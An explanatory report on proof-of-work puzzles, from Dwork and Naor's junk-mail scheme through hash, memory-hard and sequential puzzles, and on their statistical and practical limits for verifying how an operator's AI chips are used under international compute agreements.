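# Proof of work as evidence of computing, and its limits for verifying AI chips

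## What a proof of work can show

A proof of work is the answer to a computing problem that takes a lot of calculation to find and very little to check. Whoever holds a valid answer has almost certainly done the calculation, or had someone else do it. Cryptographers proposed such proofs in the early 1990s to deter junk e-mail by making senders do a calculation for each message, and the digital currency Bitcoin uses them. More recently, AI governance researchers have tried to use them to tell what the owner of a large number of AI chips is doing with those chips.

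An operator, which may be a company or a state, runs a data centre with thousands of chips and declares what they are computing. An inspector wants to check the declaration but has only a small fraction of the operator's computing power, so it cannot repeat all the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes its names for the two sides from computer security. The prover wants to show what it has done, though its claim may be false, and the verifier checks the claim.

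Governments might want such checks for the same reason they wanted them in arms control. A state that limits its own AI development while a rival secretly continues puts itself at a disadvantage, and Baker and colleagues argue that states may accept no limits unless they can verify each other's compliance. One much-discussed limit is a cap on the size of training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set the goal of giving governments high confidence that no actor is using large quantities of specialised chips for a run that breaks agreed rules, while leaving consumer devices alone and keeping developers' models and data confidential. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine a similar case for agreements between states, partly because the size of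 a run sometimes serves as a proxy for the risk from the resulting system.

Such caps are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of a recent data-centre chip, would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need 116 days. This is why large installations are of interest. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months.

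A verifier cannot rely on the chips' own records of use, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues explain in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). Even a high-end chip such as NVIDIA's H100 keeps no sealed log, and anyone with privileged control of its host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. NVIDIA sells a protected mode, Confidential Computing, but says it does not cover advanced physical attacks. A puzzle requires less trust because the verifier sends a problem, times the reply and checks the answer. The problem can consist of random numbers, so the answer reveals nothing about the operator's models.

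### From junk mail to Bitcoin

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed to curb junk email by requiring the sender's computer to evaluate a "pricing function" for each message. The function must be moderately hard to compute but easy to check. In the paper's example, the sender's computation takes ten seconds and the recipient's check takes a hundredth of a second. A thousand evaluations must also take about a thousand times as much computing as one, so that senders can't save work by doing them in bulk.

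The simplest puzzle Dwork and Naor proposed was finding a square root modulo a large prime p, where arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by p. Finding the root takes about log p multiplications by any method they knew, or roughly a thousand for a prime of the length they suggested. Checking it takes one, because the recipient squares the answer. A mail program could therefore reject messages that lack a valid answer while doing very little computation itself.

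Back (1997), in *hash cash postage implementation*, announced a similar scheme without knowing of that work. Hashcash relies on a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length that nobody can predict without computing it. The sender tries one input after another until the beginning of the output matches a target. In Back's posted example, a machine computing about 7,300 hashes per second matched 17 bits after 57,450 tries, which took about eight seconds. Back intended the resulting tokens as postage for ordinary e-mail and for anonymous remailers, services that hide who sent a message. The tokens were again quick to check, so a recipient could demand postage from everybody without being swamped by inspecting it.

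The version that matters for AI chips starts with the verifier. As Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, describe it, the verifier sends a random string σ, and the prover searches for a string x such that the hash of σ followed by x begins with t zeros. The search takes 2ᵗ attempts on average, about a trillion when t is 40, and the verifier needs a single hash to confirm the result. (The average hides a good deal of luck, so one answer measures effort only loosely.)

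The string σ is the challenge. If the prover could not predict it, the work must have been done after it was revealed. Hashcash for e-mail had no challenge, because the recipient has no way to send one before the message arrives. Back (2002) pointed out in *Hashcash* that an attacker could therefore spend a year computing tokens that all become valid on the same day, and proposed mixing in a public value that nobody can predict, such as the week's winning lottery numbers. A verifier in direct contact with the prover can do better by generating a new string on the spot.

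Jakobsson and Juels introduced the name "proof of work" in 1999 in *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*, which also supplied definitions. For an answer to be useful, a scheme needs completeness, meaning that a prover who does the work passes the check, and soundness, meaning that a prover who does less work rarely passes. Jakobsson and Juels quantified soundness by calling a scheme (w, p)-hard if a prover that performs at most w steps of computation between the start and end of the exchange convinces the verifier with probability at most p, apart from a very small allowance for what the prover has stored in advance. The prover may do any amount of computation before the exchange begins, and none of it counts towards w. Their term for soundness in this sense is "hardness", and they use "sound" for something closer to completeness.

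They added an independence condition, which requires that answering two challenges together take a prover no less work than answering them separately. This is a more exact version of Dwork and Naor's rule that handling many challenges at once must not reduce the work for each, and it is especially important for a verifier who must challenge thousands of chips at once.

The soundness of the hash puzzle rests on the assumption that no search beats trial and error. That is true of an idealised random function, but nobody has proved it of a real one. The gap mattered little for Dwork and Naor's purpose, because a spammer who found a method needing less computation would do little harm before somebody changed the function. It matters more to an inspector, because if a state had secretly learned to solve the puzzle with half the computation, its answers would look exactly as they should.

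Jakobsson and Juels also used the asymmetry in what they called a bread pudding protocol, after the dish that reuses stale bread. In this protocol, the work done for a proof also contributes to another computation that the verifier wants. As an example, they split the minting of digital coins into small puzzles for many untrusted computers to solve. Of the older schemes they reviewed, the closest to this report's subject is the "uncheatable benchmark" of Cai and colleagues, a task with only one effective method of solution, meant to stop vendors from exaggerating the speed of their machines.

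*Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008) used the hash search to put payments in order without a bank. Computers on the network gather recent transactions into a block and race to find a value that gives the block's hash the required number of leading zeros. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so anyone who wants to alter an old payment has to redo the work for that block and every later one, and then overtake the honest participants. Everyone else can check the work in a block by computing one hash. Bitcoin therefore deters tampering with a shared record by requiring work that is hard to do but easy to check, which Dwork and Naor had wanted to use against junk mail.

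### Four claims

A verifier of AI chips might hope to establish any of these from a valid answer:

- Someone spent the effort.
- This particular chip spent it.
- The chip had no capacity left for anything else.
- The work was a particular computation, such as the training run that the operator declared.

By itself, a classic proof of work supports only the claim about effort. If the challenge was fresh and the soundness assumption holds, then somebody, somewhere, very probably did about the stated amount of computing after the challenge went out.

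The early applications of proof of work did not depend on which machine did the computing. A spammer who rents a machine to compute the proofs required to send email still pays for the computing. Nakamoto described Bitcoin's voting rule as "one-CPU-one-vote", but the network weights votes by computing power, wherever it is located, so a processor twice as fast has twice the influence. Bread pudding protocols are designed so that one party's proof uses computing done by others. By contrast, a data centre inspector has to worry about outsourcing, in which a different machine answers the challenge while the chip under test trains a model. A deadline helps a little because it rules out machines that are too slow or too far away, but a fast machine in the next room can still meet it.

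A string whose hash starts with forty zeros is good evidence of a hash search, since no other method of finding one is known, but it doesn't show whether the declared training run took place. To verify the training run, the verifier needs a proof that comes out of the training itself, which designs for proofs of useful work try to provide, or has to check samples of the training by other means.

### Capacity left over

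The remaining claim, that the chip was doing nothing else, is often the one the inspector cares about most. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the verifier's task as checking that a GPU runs no undeclared work, such as hidden training. Knowing what resources a chip has helps explain what this claim involves.

Most of the chips in question are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. A GPU has thousands of general-purpose cores that can run almost any program, including hash functions. It also has tensor cores, circuits built to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) far faster than the general-purpose cores can. Monfared and colleagues cite workload studies in which matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models, so the tensor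 cores do most of the arithmetic in AI.

The high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits next to the processor in the same package. It holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while the chip is using them. The host computer has its own memory, often more than the HBM, but data from there has to cross a link many times slower than HBM. Other links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, connect GPUs at high speed so that many of them can work on a single model.

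A program can fully occupy one of these parts and leave the rest nearly free. An ordinary hash search uses a GPU's general-purpose cores but hardly touches its tensor cores, so the GPU could in principle run the search at full speed while most of its capacity for AI sits idle. Knowing that a GPU is busy is therefore of little use without knowing which part is busy.

The deeper problem is that "nothing else" is a negative claim. Bitcoin faces a similar problem, because a person who receives a coin needs to know that its previous owner has not already spent it. Nakamoto observed that confirming the absence of a transaction requires knowing about all transactions, so Bitcoin makes every transaction public. There is no such public record of a chip's activities, and an operator with something to hide would leave the incriminating entry out of any record they provided.

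A verifier can use proof of work to estimate the most other work a chip could be doing. Suppose a chip can do at most 100 units of work per second, and the verifier sends challenges that need 90 units per second and gets every answer back on time. At most 10 units per second remain for anything else. The proof of work supplies only the 90, a lower bound on work done. The 100 is an upper bound on what the hardware can do, and it has to come from another source, such as measurements or the manufacturer's specifications. The remainder rises to 30 if the operator has found a way to run the chip at 120, to 40 if the operator has a method that solves the challenges with 60, and to the full 100 if another machine is answering.

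Errors of this sort are mostly tolerable when the claim is about effort. A spammer whose computer is 20% faster than expected spends slightly less time on each message, and the scheme still works. But when the conclusion depends on the difference between two large numbers, a modest error in either number can exceed that difference.

A chip does nothing useful for its owner while it solves puzzles, so a verifier can fully occupy it only in short spot checks or when the operator says it is idle anyway. A chip that is fully occupied during a check may be free for other work right afterward.

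The verifier does not need the remainder to be zero, however. For a cap on training runs, Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. If a tenth of the capacity of the ten thousand chips from before stays unexplained, that equals the capacity of a thousand chips. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, a thousand chips would need a little over three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A 10% gap might therefore be acceptable with a cap of 10²⁶ and yearly inspections. If the cap were 10²⁵, the same thousand chips could break it in under four months.

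## Setting a hash puzzle and reading the answers

In the hash puzzle, the verifier sends a random challenge s, and the prover tries values of x until the hash H(s, x), read as a number, falls below a target.

The target sets the difficulty D, the average number of attempts needed to find a solution. A 256-bit hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so a target of 2²⁵⁶/D gives each attempt a 1 in D chance of success. Requiring t leading zero bits sets D to 2ᵗ, and a numerical target also allows difficulties between powers of two.

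Suppose a chip computes h hashes per second. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − 1/D, regardless of earlier attempts, so the chance of having no solution after t seconds is (1 − 1/D)^(ht). For large D this is almost exactly e^(−ht/D), which means solving times follow an exponential distribution with mean D/h. Monfared and colleagues show that the same holds for a GPU running thousands of searches at once, where h is the combined speed of all the searches. The solving times they measured on real GPUs roughly fit this distribution.

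The time needed to find a solution follows an exponential distribution, which is memoryless. A prover that has searched for a minute without success is therefore no closer to a solution than when it started, and it loses no progress by pausing. It could train a model for ten seconds and then resume the search, or it could give half of the candidate values to another machine and finish in half the time. The solution would look the same as one from an uninterrupted search on a single machine.

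### Many easy puzzles instead of one hard one

A chip that computes 10⁹ hashes per second solves a puzzle with D = 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in about 69 seconds on average. But 13.5% of solutions arrive within 10 seconds, half within 48 seconds, and 5% take longer than 206 seconds. A verifier who doesn't know the chip's speed and receives one solution after 69 seconds can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the speed is between 25 million and 3.7 billion hashes per second.

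Even with a deadline, a single puzzle does not reliably show whether a chip is using all its computing power on it. To let an honest chip pass 95% of the time, the verifier has to wait 206 seconds. A chip that uses 80% of its computing power on the puzzle meets that deadline 91% of the time, and one that uses only a third meets it 63% of the time.

A verifier can estimate speed more accurately by asking for many solutions to easier puzzles, so that good and bad luck largely cancel. If a solution takes D hashes on average and the hardware computes h hashes per second, the time to find one solution has a mean and standard deviation both equal to D/h. The total time for n independent solutions has mean nD/h and standard deviation √n × D/h, so the relative error of a speed estimate is about 1/√n. Estimating the speed to within 5% at 95% confidence requires 1.96/√n = 0.05, or about 1,540 solutions.

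With D lowered to 2²⁶, about 67 million, the chip finds a solution every 0.067 seconds on average and all 1,540 in about 103 seconds. The prover computes about 10¹¹ hashes and the verifier computes 1,540. A single puzzle with the same total work would take only one hash to verify, but the relative error would be around 100%.

Back credits Juels and Brainard with the idea of splitting a puzzle into sub-puzzles to make the work of solving it more predictable. *RFC 8019* (Nir and Smyslov, 2016) included this method in an internet standard for servers that set up encrypted connections. A server under attack can require four solutions from each client before committing memory to the connection. Nir and Smyslov chose four as a compromise, because more solutions would reduce the variation but give the overloaded server more to check.

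Four solutions still leave a relative error of 50%, which is visible in their test on a 2013 laptop. A puzzle with 18 zero bits took 3.4 seconds. One with 19 should have taken twice as long but took 3.9 seconds, and one with 20 took 10.9 seconds. An inspector of AI chips has much less need to limit the number of solutions, since even a slow computer can check 1,540 hashes in a fraction of a second.

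*Proof of Work Without All the Work* (2017) describes a puzzle that takes a predictable total amount of hashing, with both an upper and a lower limit. The number of solutions it requires grows with the logarithm of a participant's hashing speed, and each solution is slightly easier than it would be if the participant's hashing budget were divided evenly among them. This margin allows for bad luck, so an honest participant finishes within budget, while a cheat can't solve the puzzle with much less hashing than the budget.

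A verifier can also make solving times less variable by limiting the number of possible answers. In an example from Jakobsson and Juels, the verifier picks a random string, hashes it, and sends the hash together with all but k bits of the string. The prover has at most 2ᵏ possibilities to try, so its solving time is spread evenly between zero and a maximum. A verifier would need only about a third as many of these puzzles as ordinary hash puzzles for the same accuracy. But the verifier knows the solution from the start. Back points out that this rules out a public audit where the verifier has an interest in the result, because the verifier can produce as many solutions as it likes. An inspectorate that wanted to protect an ally could fabricate a passing record without doing the work that ordinary hash puzzles would require.

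### Telling full effort from 80%

A verifier usually needs a decision rather than an estimate. For example, to tell whether a chip is using all of its capacity on the puzzles or only 80%, the verifier lets it search for a fixed time and counts the solutions.

Let N be the number of solutions that a chip at full effort finds on average in that time. The chip at 80% finds 0.8N on average. Both counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. If the verifier accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, the pass mark has to lie 1.645 standard deviations below the honest average and 1.645 above the other:

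N − 1.645√N = 0.8N + 1.645√(0.8N)

Dividing by √N and rearranging gives 0.2√N = 1.645 × (1 + √0.8) = 3.12. So √N is about 15.6 and N about 243. The chip passes if it returns at least 218 solutions. At D = 2²⁶ and 10⁹ hashes per second, the test takes 16 seconds.

Monfared and colleagues give two tests of this kind, one that counts solutions in a fixed time and one that times a fixed number of solutions. For the second, they recommend at least about 20 solutions. Using 20 is enough to keep false alarms at a chosen rate, but the test then reliably catches only large shortfalls. With a 5% false alarm rate, a chip at half effort passes about 7% of the time, and a chip at 80% effort passes about 72% of the time.

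Finer distinctions get expensive quickly. Halving the share of capacity that the verifier wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of solutions, as these figures for the same chip, difficulty and error rates show:

| Capacity kept back | Expected solutions at full effort | Length of test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 243 | 16 seconds |
| 10% | 1,030 | 69 seconds |
| 5% | 4,220 | 4.7 minutes |
| 1% | 108,000 | 2 hours |

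Error rates of 5% are also too high for a large site. If ten thousand honest chips each take the test once, about 500 fail. Cutting both error rates to one in a million removes nearly all of these false alarms. It raises N for the 80% test from 243 to about 2,030, but the test still takes only 136 seconds.

The verifier can shorten any of these tests by making the puzzles even easier. At D = 2²⁰, a chip finds the 108,000 solutions for the 1% test in under two minutes instead of two hours. Checking the solutions from ten thousand chips takes about a billion hashes, or roughly one second on one of the chips under test. The verifier can therefore reduce the effect of luck with little time or computing. An error in the assumed top speed of the chip is harder to deal with, because it does not shrink as the chip finds more solutions.

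### Fresh challenges and deadlines

These calculations assume that the prover has done no work on the puzzles before the test begins. If an operator could predict the challenges, it could stockpile solutions, as the attacker does in Back's example. It could solve next month's puzzles while its chips were idle, then submit the solutions while the chips trained a model.

The challenge must be unpredictable as well as different each time. The date changes every day, but anyone could predict it and solve the puzzle in advance. A random 128-bit string makes this impractical. One chip hashing for a year could solve about 470 million puzzles at D = 2²⁶, and the chance that the verifier's challenge would be among them is around 1 in 10³⁰.

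Fresh challenges show that the work began only after they were issued, but the verifier also needs a deadline. Without one, a slow machine or a chip mostly busy with other work will eventually return every solution. The deadline can be tight for a batch of 1,540 solutions. A chip working at full capacity averages 103 seconds and finishes within 108 seconds about 95% of the time, while a chip using 80% of its capacity averages 129 seconds.

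Nir and Smyslov suggest putting a timestamp inside the challenge, protected so that the prover cannot alter it. The prover returns the challenge with the solution, and the verifier uses the timestamp to work out how long the prover took. A verifier with thousands of tests in progress therefore does not have to record when each one started.

Network delay complicates the timing. Jakobsson and Juels leave this delay out of their definitions for simplicity. Monfared and colleagues send a new challenge after every solution and extend the time limit to allow for the delay. If each round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the allowance for 1,540 puzzles is 31 seconds, on top of the 103 seconds of hashing. The chip has nothing to hash during those 31 seconds, so it could do other work for 23% of the test.

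The verifier can avoid this by sending one challenge and asking for 1,540 different values of x, much as *RFC 8019* does with four. The prover still cannot begin early, and the delay occurs only once. However, the verifier then learns almost nothing about how far away the solving machine is. Sending the challenge to a machine 10,000 kilometres away and getting the solutions back takes about a tenth of a second over optical fibre, while the total solving time varies by 2.6 seconds through luck. Separate challenges would expose such a relay, because it would add about a tenth of a second to each puzzle, which is longer than the average puzzle takes to solve.

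Placing the verifier's own device inside the data centre largely removes the conflict. Delays there can be under a millisecond, so separate challenges leave the chip little idle time and still rule out distant machines. They don't rule out a fast machine nearby, such as one specialised for hashing.

### Reused answers and savings in bulk

If every chip in a data centre received the same challenge, one chip could solve it and the operator could submit the solution for all of them. Back describes two precautions against a similar reuse of Hashcash tokens. The hash includes the name of the service, so a token made for one server is invalid at another, and each server keeps a list of the tokens it has accepted. Including the date in the hash lets the server delete old entries.

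For chips, the equivalent is to include each chip's identifier in the hash, so that the prover searches for an x that makes H(s, identifier, x) fall below the target. The verifier can then broadcast a single s and still give each chip a different puzzle. It must also reject repeated values of x, or the prover could fill a whole batch with copies of one solution.

Stebila, Kuppusamy and colleagues (2011), in *Stronger difficulty notions for client puzzles and denial-of-service-resistant protocols*, bind a puzzle even more closely to its setting by including the names of both parties and a random value from each. The server also rejects any exchange it has already accepted. This stops an attacker from claiming a client's work or redirecting it to a different server. It works because the client and the attacker are opponents. In a data centre, one operator controls all the machines, and any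 of them can hash a string containing another chip's serial number. Including the serial number therefore makes the operator do the work once for each chip it declares, but doesn't show which chip did it.

Giving every chip a different puzzle is still not enough if solving the puzzles together takes less work than solving them separately. Jakobsson and Juels's independence condition was meant to prevent this, but Stebila and colleagues argue that this and other early definitions were too weak, and they give examples of puzzles that are hard to solve individually but easy to solve in bulk.

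In one of these designs, the verifier derives all its puzzles from a single secret key. If searching for the key takes about as long as solving one puzzle, the prover can find it once and use it to solve the rest, so ten thousand puzzles would take little more computation than one.

Another design asks for two inputs with the same hash. Each new hash that the prover computes can match any of those it has stored, so it finds pairs faster as its store grows. Finding n pairs takes only √n times as much work as finding one, so ten thousand pairs take only a hundred times as much work as one. The example comes from MicroMint, a digital payment scheme whose inventors wanted coins to be cheaper to produce in bulk.

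A third weakness appears only when a verifier sets many puzzles. Some puzzles require a long calculation modulo a large number N, and anyone who knows the factors of N can take a shortcut. Stebila and colleagues consider a 500-bit N and puzzles that take 2²⁰ operations each. Factoring N takes about 2⁴⁹ operations, as many as solving about 2²⁹ puzzles without the shortcut, so it saves work only beyond that number. A verifier that sent 1,540 such puzzles to each of ten thousand chips would pass that number in its 35th round of tests.

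The hash puzzle has none of these weaknesses if the hash function behaves ideally. Stebila and colleagues proved that, under this condition, a prover who computes q hashes has at most a (q + n)/(nD) chance of finding n solutions to Hashcash puzzles. They believed this was the first formal justification of Hashcash's security. The bound never understates the prover's chance of success, but it can greatly overstate it. For a chip at 80% effort that needs 218 solutions to pass, the bound is 89%, while the Poisson calculation gives about 5%.

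Proofs like this one are easy to get slightly wrong. Groza and Warinschi pointed out that an earlier version of the paper gave an invalid bound for a related puzzle. The bound did not account for a prover who gets lucky on one puzzle and spends the saved attempts on another. The test above allows for this because it compares the total number of solutions with the total time.

### The assumption that nothing beats guessing

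These proofs use an ideal hash function called a random oracle, which returns a fresh random number for every new input and the same number whenever an input is repeated. The only way to learn anything about an output is to submit the input. Every attempt at the puzzle is therefore an independent draw. The formulas in this section follow from that, as do the claims that work on other challenges doesn't help with the current one and that solving puzzles in bulk saves no work.

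No real hash function is a random oracle, since each one is a short published program. The puzzle needs the function to have a property called puzzle friendliness, which means that once part of the input has been chosen at random from a very large set, nobody can find the rest much faster than by guessing. Puzzle friendliness is an assumption about each function, supported by cryptographers' failure to find a better method. It does not follow from the properties cryptographers usually demand of hash functions. Stebila and colleagues considered the standard ones for a closely related hash puzzle and found none suitable, partly because those properties do not cover solving many puzzles at once.

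Even if the hash function has no flaw, the work per guess depends on how the prover computes it. SHA-256, the hash function used in Bitcoin, processes its input in blocks of 64 bytes. If the challenge fills the first block, the prover can process that block once and reuse the result for every guess x, which cuts the work per guess roughly in half. This shortcut is well known and harmless as long as the verifier accounts for it when calculating how fast the chip can make guesses.

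The secret shortcut discussed earlier would be far more damaging. Asking for more solutions would not expose it, because a chip that needs half the attempts and makes half the effort would produce results with the same average and spread as an honest chip's. *RFC 8019* lets the server specify the function for each puzzle, so that operators can retire one that turns out to be weak. A verifier could do the same, but it would have to learn of the weakness before switching.

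## Choosing work that fits the hardware

A hash puzzle measures hashing, and GPUs hash much more slowly than machines built for it. The Antminer S21, a Bitcoin mining machine that Bitmain has sold since 2024, makes about 200 trillion attempts per second at Bitcoin's puzzle and draws 3,500 watts. A fast GPU makes roughly ten billion attempts per second. Comparing them by energy is fairer because the S21 contains hundreds of chips, but the S21 still makes more than two thousand times as many attempts per joule as the GPU.

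An operator with ten thousand GPUs could hide one Bitcoin mining machine, run it at half speed, and answer every GPU's hash puzzles while all the GPUs trained a model. The verifier could switch to a hash function that existing mining chips, which compute only Bitcoin's, do not support. But a hash circuit is small and simple, so a state that can obtain thousands of AI chips can probably have a chip made for the new function.

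A GPU is worse at hashing than a mining chip because it is built to run almost any program and spends much of its energy fetching instructions and moving data. The mining chip instead has many copies of a circuit that computes the hash. The verifier therefore needs a task that no other hardware does much better than the chip being tested. For an AI chip, the candidates are tasks that depend on its fast memory or its tensor cores.

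### Functions that need memory

A memory-hard function needs a large amount of memory to compute efficiently. Specialised chips have a smaller advantage on such functions, because a gigabyte of memory costs about as much for a custom chip as for any other. Colin Percival designed an early one, scrypt, in 2009 to protect passwords. An attacker trying billions of passwords on custom hardware has to pay for memory for every guess in progress.

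The core of scrypt works on m blocks of data, in two phases:

1. **Filling.** The program hashes the input to get the next block, hashes that block to get another, and so on, until it has stored m blocks.
2. **Reading.** It treats part of its latest result as a number j between 0 and m − 1, mixes stored block j into the result, and hashes again. It does this m times.

Because j depends on a result the program has just computed, nobody can tell which block comes next until the current step is finished. With about a million blocks of 1 KiB each (m = 2²⁰), scrypt fills 1 GiB and takes about 2.1 million hashing steps.

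A prover can make a time-memory trade-off by storing only some of the blocks and recomputing the others when it needs them. If it stores every second block, half of its reads require one extra hashing step. If it stores every tenth, a read requires 4.5 extra steps on average.

To compare such strategies, cryptographers add up the memory in use after each round of the computation, much as a cloud provider bills for gigabyte-hours. *Memory-Hard Proofs of Work* (Blocki and Smearsoll, 2025) writes this cumulative memory complexity as the sum of |σᵢ|, where σᵢ is everything the algorithm keeps in memory after round i. An algorithm may compute many hashes in parallel within one round. The sum is a better measure than peak memory because an operator running many copies can stagger them, so that one copy uses memory another has just released.

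For scrypt with m blocks, the strategies compare as follows:

| Blocks stored | Hashing steps | Cumulative memory cost, in block-steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2m | 1.5m² |
| Every second | 2.5m | m² |
| Every tenth | 6.5m | 0.6m² |
| Only one | about 0.5m² | about 0.5m² |

With a million blocks, a prover that stores only one needs about 260,000 times as many steps as a prover that stores them all. However few blocks the prover stores, its cumulative cost is at least a third of the honest prover's. In 2017 Joël Alwen and colleagues proved that every method of computing scrypt has a cost proportional to m², if the hash function behaves as a random oracle.

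This protects well against someone building a password-cracking machine, who pays for both memory and time. The second row should worry an inspector, because a prover can free half the memory by doing only 25% more hashing, and a GPU may have that much computing to spare. A valid answer therefore shows that the prover used a certain combination of memory and time, but showing that the memory was full at any particular moment takes a different kind of test.

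Argon2, which won an open password-hashing competition in 2015, combines the two phases. It computes each new 1 KiB block from the previous block and an older one, and it can pass over the memory several times. In the Argon2d variant, the contents of the previous block determine which older block to read. Argon2i reads in a fixed order, so somebody who observes the memory accesses learns nothing about the password. However, Argon2i is easier than Argon2d to compute with less memory. A verifier's challenge is not secret, so Argon2d suits verification better.

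The amount of memory per attempt is hard to set for a GPU. The digital currency Litecoin uses scrypt with only 128 KiB, which fits on the processor chip, and manufacturers now sell Litecoin machines that are far more efficient than GPUs. At 1 GiB per attempt, a specialised chip gains much less, but an H100 with 80 GB of memory can run only about seventy attempts at once. Each attempt is essentially one long chain of steps, so most of the GPU's thousands of cores sit idle.

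Ordinary servers can also compete with GPUs on puzzles that need a lot of memory, since many have more memory than a GPU. But GPUs read their memory faster. An H100 reads at about 3.35 terabytes per second, compared with roughly half a terabyte per second for a server processor. Only a puzzle that makes full use of this bandwidth and has a tight deadline would stop the host computer from solving it in place of its GPU.

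### The price of checking

A verifier can check an Argon2 output only by rerunning the function with the same amount of memory. If every chip in a data centre computed Argon2 once per challenge, the verifier would need as much computing power as the data centre.

Checking again takes much less computation than proving if the prover needs many attempts. As in the hash puzzle, the verifier can ask for values of x that bring the output of Argon2 below a target. With a difficulty of 1,000, the prover runs the function a thousand times on average to find each solution, and the verifier runs it once to check.

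Even so, the verifier has to do much more computation than with plain hashing. Suppose a chip can run the function 1,000 times per second, and the verifier wants to distinguish full effort from 80% effort with 5% error rates. This takes about 243 solutions per chip, or about four minutes of testing. To check the solutions from ten thousand chips, the verifier has to run the function 2.4 million times, which would take one of the tested chips 40 minutes. A fast GPU could check the same number of SHA-256 solutions in less than a thousandth of a second.

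The verifier can reduce this work by checking only a random sample of the solutions. A chip at 80% effort finds about 194 solutions and needs 218 to pass, so 24 of its submissions would have to be fake. If the verifier checks 20 of the 218, it has about a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. Checking ten thousand chips this way takes a little over three minutes.

Blocki and Smearsoll make even a single long computation quick to check. Their prover works through a graph, a network of nodes joined by arrows, and computes a label for each node by hashing the challenge with the labels of the nodes that point to it. It then hashes the labels in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one value is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final value, its root, commits the prover to every label. The root also determines a random selection of nodes. For each one, the prover reveals the label,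 the labels it depends on, and the hashes that connect them to the root.

With a million labels, each depending on two others, checking one node takes about 60 hashes. If 1% of the labels are wrong, checking 460 random nodes finds at least one error 99% of the time. The verifier computes about 28,000 hashes for these checks, compared with about two million for the prover.

A prover could still pass with a few wrong labels, so the graph must be depth-robust, meaning that long chains of dependent labels remain even after many nodes are removed. For a suitable graph of m nodes, Blocki and Smearsoll prove that anyone who produces a valid answer almost certainly has cumulative memory use of at least order m²/log m. A cheating prover can alter a label, get a new root, and hope for a more favorable selection of nodes. A verifier in live contact with the prover can prevent this by choosing the nodes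 itself after it receives the root.

### Equihash

Equihash, which Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich introduced in 2016, takes a lot of memory to solve and very little to check. The prover must find a set of inputs whose hashes combine to all zeros under XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 wherever they agree. The digital currency Zcash uses a version with 200-bit hashes and 512 inputs per solution.

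The prover starts with a list of about two million hashes. It sorts them, finds pairs that agree in their first 20 bits, and replaces each pair with its XOR, which begins with 20 zeros. Two million random hashes contain about two million such pairs, so the list stays about the same length. After eight such rounds, each on the next 20 bits, the entries begin with 160 zeros. The prover then looks for pairs that agree in the remaining 40 bits and can expect to find about two. Each of these pairs traces back to 512 of the original inputs.

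All this takes on the order of 100 megabytes, and moving the lists in and out of memory limits the speed. Sorting also divides well among many cores, so it suits a GPU better than a long scrypt chain does. The verifier checks a solution by computing and combining 512 hashes, which takes almost no memory. It also checks that the partial matches occurred in the required order, so the prover can't use a different method that might need less memory.

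Equihash did not prevent the development of specialised hardware. In 2018 Bitmain began selling a machine for Zcash's version that found roughly ten times as many solutions per joule as the GPUs of the time. This advantage is much smaller than the thousandfold one for SHA-256, but it is enough for one machine to produce the proofs expected of several GPUs.

The claimed memory requirement has held up less well. Biryukov and Khovratovich argued that solving the puzzle with less memory would take much more time. In 2017 Leo Alcock and Ling Ren refuted the argument and concluded that no such penalty had been proven. In 2026 Lili Tang and colleagues showed how to cut the memory by about 70% while only doubling the time. A verifier that used Equihash to infer how much of a GPU's memory was in use would have had to revise its estimate sharply.

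### Work that more processors cannot speed up

All the puzzles so far can be shared among many machines. Sequential functions are designed so that sharing doesn't help. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known example in 1996 for time-lock puzzles, which keep a message secret until somebody has computed for long enough. The prover receives a number x and a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and computes

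y = x^(2^T) mod N

by squaring x, squaring the result, and so on, T times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a second processor has nothing to start on. Several processors can share the arithmetic within one squaring, but the gain is small and soon runs out. A faster processor does help. Peikert and Tang (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work*, note that processors differ much less in speed than buyers differ in how many they can afford.

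Differences in speed between types of hardware can still be large. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary desktop processor. A team led by Simon Peffers solved it the same year in about two months, about twenty times faster, using a reprogrammable chip configured for squaring.

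For example, with N = 77, x = 5 and T = 5, the successive squares modulo N are 25, 9, 4, 16 and 25, so y = 25.

A proof of sequential work convinces a verifier that somebody has done a long chain of steps like this. A verifiable delay function also has only one correct output for each input, so the prover cannot choose among several valid answers. Repeated squaring becomes a verifiable delay function once the prover can show cheaply that y is right. Benjamin Wesolowski's method, published in 2019, does this in four steps:

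1. The prover computes y and sends it.
2. The verifier picks a large random prime ℓ and sends it back.
3. The prover divides 2^T by ℓ, which gives a quotient q and a remainder r. It sends π = x^q mod N.
4. The verifier computes r itself and accepts if π^ℓ · x^r = y mod N.

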